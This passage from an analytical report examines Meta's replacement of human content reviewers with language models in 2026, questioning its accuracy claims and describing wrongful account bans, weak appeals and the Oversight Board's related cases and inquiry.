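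Meta reported more modest average results in June, when it said its models made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. It did not give the humans' error rate. If reviewers removed 900 violations and 100 harmless posts, and "mistakes" means the number of harmless posts removed, the models would remove 990 violations and 87 harmless posts.

| | Correct removals | Wrongful removals | Precision |
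|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewers | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Models | 990 | 87 | about 92% |

This is a small gain on both counts. The models would still wrongly remove 87 posts, and users would need a way to get them back.

An average can also conceal subjects or languages in which the models do worse than people. Let *s* be the share of reviewers' mistakes that fall in one group of posts, *c* the change in mistakes there, and *d* the change everywhere else. Then

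overall change = *sc* + (1 − *s*)*d*.

If 5% of reviewers' mistakes were in languages that the models understand badly, and the models made twice as many mistakes as reviewers in those languages, Meta could still report 13% fewer mistakes overall if the models made 19% fewer in the other languages. If sexual solicitation accounted for a quarter of reviewers' mistakes, a 60% reduction in those mistakes would lower the total by 15%. The models could then make slightly more mistakes than reviewers on everything else and still reach the reported 13% reduction. These shares are invented because Meta has not published the real ones.

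Most of its other results also lack something a reader would need to judge them.

| Result reported by Meta | What Meta did not disclose |
|---|---|
| 13% fewer mistakes than humans | Humans' error rate, sample size, results by rule and language |
| 10% more violations found | How many violations humans and models both missed |
| Over twice as much sexual solicitation caught | The number of posts tested and the original rate of mistakes |
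| 5,000 more scam attempts stopped a day | How many harmless messages or accounts it blocked |
| User reports of the most impersonated celebrities down by over 80% | How many fan accounts or people with the same name it removed |
| Views of ads with scams and other serious violations down by 7% | How many honest advertisers it rejected |

It also matters which humans the models beat. Counting mistakes requires a set of correct answers, and Meta's most experienced reviewers may have supplied those while ordinary contractors served as the comparison. Doing better than a contractor who has less than a minute per post is much easier than doing better than an expert. In OpenAI's 2023 test, for example, GPT-4 matched only the lightly trained moderators.

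It is also unclear which model the figures describe. The Financial Times reported in June that Meta had been using Google's Gemini but had recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. In November Meta again said that its models made 13% fewer mistakes and found 10% more violations, and attributed the figures to its "latest tests". Two different models could happen to get the same scores, or Meta could have been repeating an older result. Since models can reach different decisions under the same policy, Meta should say which model it tested and when.

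Some evidence comes from outside these tests. The prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credited language models with closing gaps in enforcement. Prevalence measures what people saw, but it would also have fallen if the models had removed more nudity of every kind, including the breast cancer posts that Meta's rules allow. To rule this out, Meta would have to publish precision for its nudity rule alone.

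Over the same period, violent and graphic content became more common on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta blamed on world events. Its explanations for both trends may be right, but it published no comparison that would let others check them. Overall precision was still above 90% on both services at the end of June, so the models had not caused a general collapse in accuracy by then.

### What employees described

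Employees gave the Guardian a much worse account in November, which Harrison Dupré (2026) summarises in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They described "skeleton teams", some with only half or two-thirds of their former staff. They said the AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often removed posts they should have left up. One employee had repeatedly tried to contact teams about a problem, only to find that Meta had disbanded them.

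These employees were anonymous and gave no error rates. They may also judge the replacement harshly because they watched colleagues lose their jobs. But they were well placed to see what happened after a model made a mistake, which an accuracy test doesn't measure. In its reply, as Harrison Dupré quotes it, Meta repeated the test results, denied political bias and pointed out that users could appeal, but did not address the missing staff.

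Meta and its employees could both be right. A model may do better than a hurried contractor on most posts and worse than a specialist on the few that depend on local politics or an unfamiliar joke. If Meta replaces both the contractor and the specialist, its decisions improve on average but get worse on the difficult posts.

Some of the trouble may also come from cuts that had little to do with moderation. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes a Reuters investigation into an internal plan to shrink many of Meta's teams by 60%, which assumed that AI would let the remaining staff do as much as before. As in spring 2020, outsiders can't easily separate the effects of new software from those of losing staff. Meta could, by comparing subjects where it introduced the models but kept the staff with subjects where it introduced the models and cut staff.

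### Accounts banned by mistake

Losing an account usually does more harm than losing a post. Users were complaining about wrongful bans long before the March announcement. By August 2025, tens of thousands of people had said that Meta banned them in error, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. More than 500 contacted the BBC. Meta had accused many of them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, and some feared that the police would get involved.

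The BBC's *'There is a problem'* reported that other users lost the pages they used for work or to keep in touch with relatives. In *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'* (Knowles, 2026), one mother said she could no longer reach a diabetes support group she relied on for her daughter.

ABC7 News' *More Facebook, Instagram accounts falsely linked to predatory behavior restored* refers to 635,000 accounts that Meta removed at the time for sexualising children. Even if Meta had been right about 98% of them, an excellent rate by the standard of its ordinary removals, it would have wrongly linked 12,700 accounts to child abuse. The public doesn't know the real error rate. Meta told the BBC it had no evidence of a wider problem.

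The complaints continued in 2026. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes several people interviewed by the New York Times, including Camille Hanson, who taught English with her husband through accounts with nearly a million followers. In March Meta told them they had broken its rules on fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review.

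Athenia Rodney, who had run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta's staff on LinkedIn. None of this worked until the Times intervened. Her case shows how a moderation system can correctly classify what an account posted and still punish the wrong person.

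Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five of the accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, these cases don't show that the new models are worse than human reviewers. The bans in 2025 don't show this either. Both sets of bans are still good evidence about appeals, a safeguard that Meta had said people would continue to handle.

### Whether a person heard the appeal

Users often can't tell whether a person reviewed their appeal. Tina Peterson, who used Instagram for her design work and had linked her teenage son's account to her own, told ABC7 News that Meta made the ban permanent within 30 minutes of her appeal. That seems quick for a human review, though a reviewer with a short queue could manage it. Hanson's week-long wait doesn't prove that a person read her appeal either. Notebookcheck pointed out that Meta had said people handled these decisions.

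According to Meta's March page, people make "the final decision" on appeals of disabled accounts. This could still mean that software rejects most appeals and a person sees only those that reach a last stage. Constantin adds that some of the thousands of staff Meta laid off after March had worked on bans and appeals.

In one of the BBC's cases, summarised by Slashdot, the BBC understood that a human moderator had reviewed the user's ban in June 2025 and upheld it. Instagram restored the account at the end of July and told the user he had done nothing wrong, but banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about his experience.

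Human review was therefore not enough. One likely reason is that Meta never told any of the users in the BBC's examples which post had broken its rules. Hanson didn't find out either. People who don't know which post was at issue can't explain the joke, report that someone hacked them or point to an exception in the policy. The second reviewer then has little more to go on than the first one did, and will tend to make the same mistake.

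Because the Hansons ran their business from Portugal, the EU's Digital Services Act should have given them reasons for losing their accounts, an appeal that was not fully automated, and access to an outside dispute body. But Meta rarely gave Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, the content at issue in account disputes, so the Hansons might have won there by default and still not recovered their accounts.

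Several people got their accounts back only after a newspaper or television station contacted Meta. Constantin reports that more than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

### The Oversight Board's account cases

The Oversight Board could not help most of these users, because its charter does not let it hear users' appeals over disabled accounts. Meta referred the Board's first case about a disabled account, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). The decision, published on 4 June, concerned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had twice posted a picture of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face.

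The Board agreed that Meta was right to ban the account permanently, but was worried by how long this had taken. Meta had not reviewed either threat promptly, and acted only because the journalist knew people who worked there. They raised her complaint twice. The first time, Meta removed a post that insulted her but missed the threats. The Board observed that a user without such connections would have had no recourse. Five months later, one of the employees who spoke to the Guardian said that even people who knew someone at Meta now found it very hard to get help.

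The Board also criticised Instagram's penalties. Meta had restricted the user's account ten times, but each restriction only stopped him from broadcasting live, and the case concerned ordinary posts. Instagram had no penalty between this and a permanent ban. The rules were also hard to follow, as one of Meta's pages stated that a user might face a 30-day posting restriction after five strikes, while another gave the number as ten. Meta's new support assistant, which is meant to explain these rules to users, could give either answer.

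The Oversight Board accepted comments from more than 750 people, most of whom wrote about their own bans. One user wrote on the Board's *Public Comments Portal* that Meta had suspended and reinstated the same account several times before banning it permanently. Others said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. In Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026), Board member Michael McConnell described appeals as often "opaque, impractical or unavailable".

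The Board's main principle for appeals was that running the same decision through the same automated process is not an effective review. If a reviewer wrongly bans one innocent user in ten, a second reviewer with the same error rate but independent mistakes would uphold only a tenth of those bans. A program given the same information again will usually uphold nearly all of them. The Board therefore wanted users to be able to give written reasons and people to review uncertain cases first. It treated the case as a pilot and made no formal recommendations, so Meta did not have to respond to these principles one by one.

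On 2 December the Oversight Board announced another account case in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). In February 2026 Meta disabled an Instagram account whose profile picture showed leaders of Romania's wartime dictatorship and the fascist Iron Guard. The account's name included a racial slur, and it had posted nothing besides the picture. Meta argues that a profile picture expresses an account's identity and purpose, so this one signalled support for a banned organisation. The Board will consider how much context Meta should need before it disables an account over its name or picture.

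Neither case is well suited to finding out why wrongful bans survive appeals. Meta chose to refer both to the Oversight Board, and the Board heard nothing from the account holder in the earlier one. In the Romanian case, a human reviewer made the decision after two users reported the account, and its owner did not appeal. The Board would learn more from a random sample of rejected appeals, along with the information Meta's reviewer or program had in each case.

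### The Board's inquiry into language models

The Board's co-chairs had responded to Meta's plan within days. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better explanations and less distressing work for reviewers. They also warned that AI still struggled with sarcasm and coded language and might not keep up with a fast-moving crisis. They urged Meta to publish the results of its tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) across different cultures and conflict zones.

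On 1 October the Oversight Board opened a wider inquiry, announced in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board asked the public how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when a model should pass a case to a person, and how outsiders could audit the results. It also asked for research on languages with little training data. The Board plans to issue guidance for the whole industry.

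The Board also has early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so its members can ask about the model in use, the test samples and the results by language, which outside researchers can't do. But confidentiality may limit what they can tell the public, as it did with the number of copies Meta removed in the Colombian cartoon case.

### Who would notice a bad rule

Besides applying Meta's rules, reviewers used to show the people who wrote the rules, directly or indirectly, where they caused trouble. Facebook's policy staff often learned of a gap in the rules because a reviewer was unsure or two reviewers disagreed. Feedback from reviewers also helped show Meta how many removals the word "shaheed" caused.

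Reviewers removed the napalm photograph thousands of times without getting the rule changed. Because they were not allowed to question rules, replacing them is a smaller loss than replacing people whose doubts reached someone in charge.

Still, large numbers of reviewers were likely to come across rare problems. Suppose a rule produces an absurd result in one of every 100,000 decisions. When Facebook's reviewers handled about three million items a day, they would have seen about 30 such cases daily. A random audit of 10,000 decisions would have only about a 10% chance of including one. Some reviewers would have followed the rule without comment, but a few complaints would have been enough to alert a supervisor who was willing to listen.

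Models don't supply these warnings unless engineers build a way to collect them. A model that applies a clear but bad rule may assign high confidence to every decision. Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions, so a model can learn to reproduce the results of a bad rule and score well for it. If human review of some subjects falls by 90%, Meta will also have far fewer new human decisions to correct the model as slang and events change.

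Meta could replace some of what it loses by running two different models on the same posts and sending their disagreements to policy staff, much as Facebook once compared its reviewers. That would find unclear rules, but it could miss clear but bad ones, because both models may apply them in the same way. To find bad rules, specialists would need to look at decisions that followed the rules and say whether they liked the results. Meta plans to strengthen its own team of specialists, who could do this if the company gave them time.

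Appeals could also become more useful than they were under human review. A language model can read millions of written explanations and group those that describe the same problem, which Facebook's reviewers never had time to do. If several hundred people explained that they had posted a famous photograph from the Vietnam War, the model could flag their appeals to the policy team within a day. This requires an appeal form that lets users explain themselves and a policy team that still has staff to read the model's reports.
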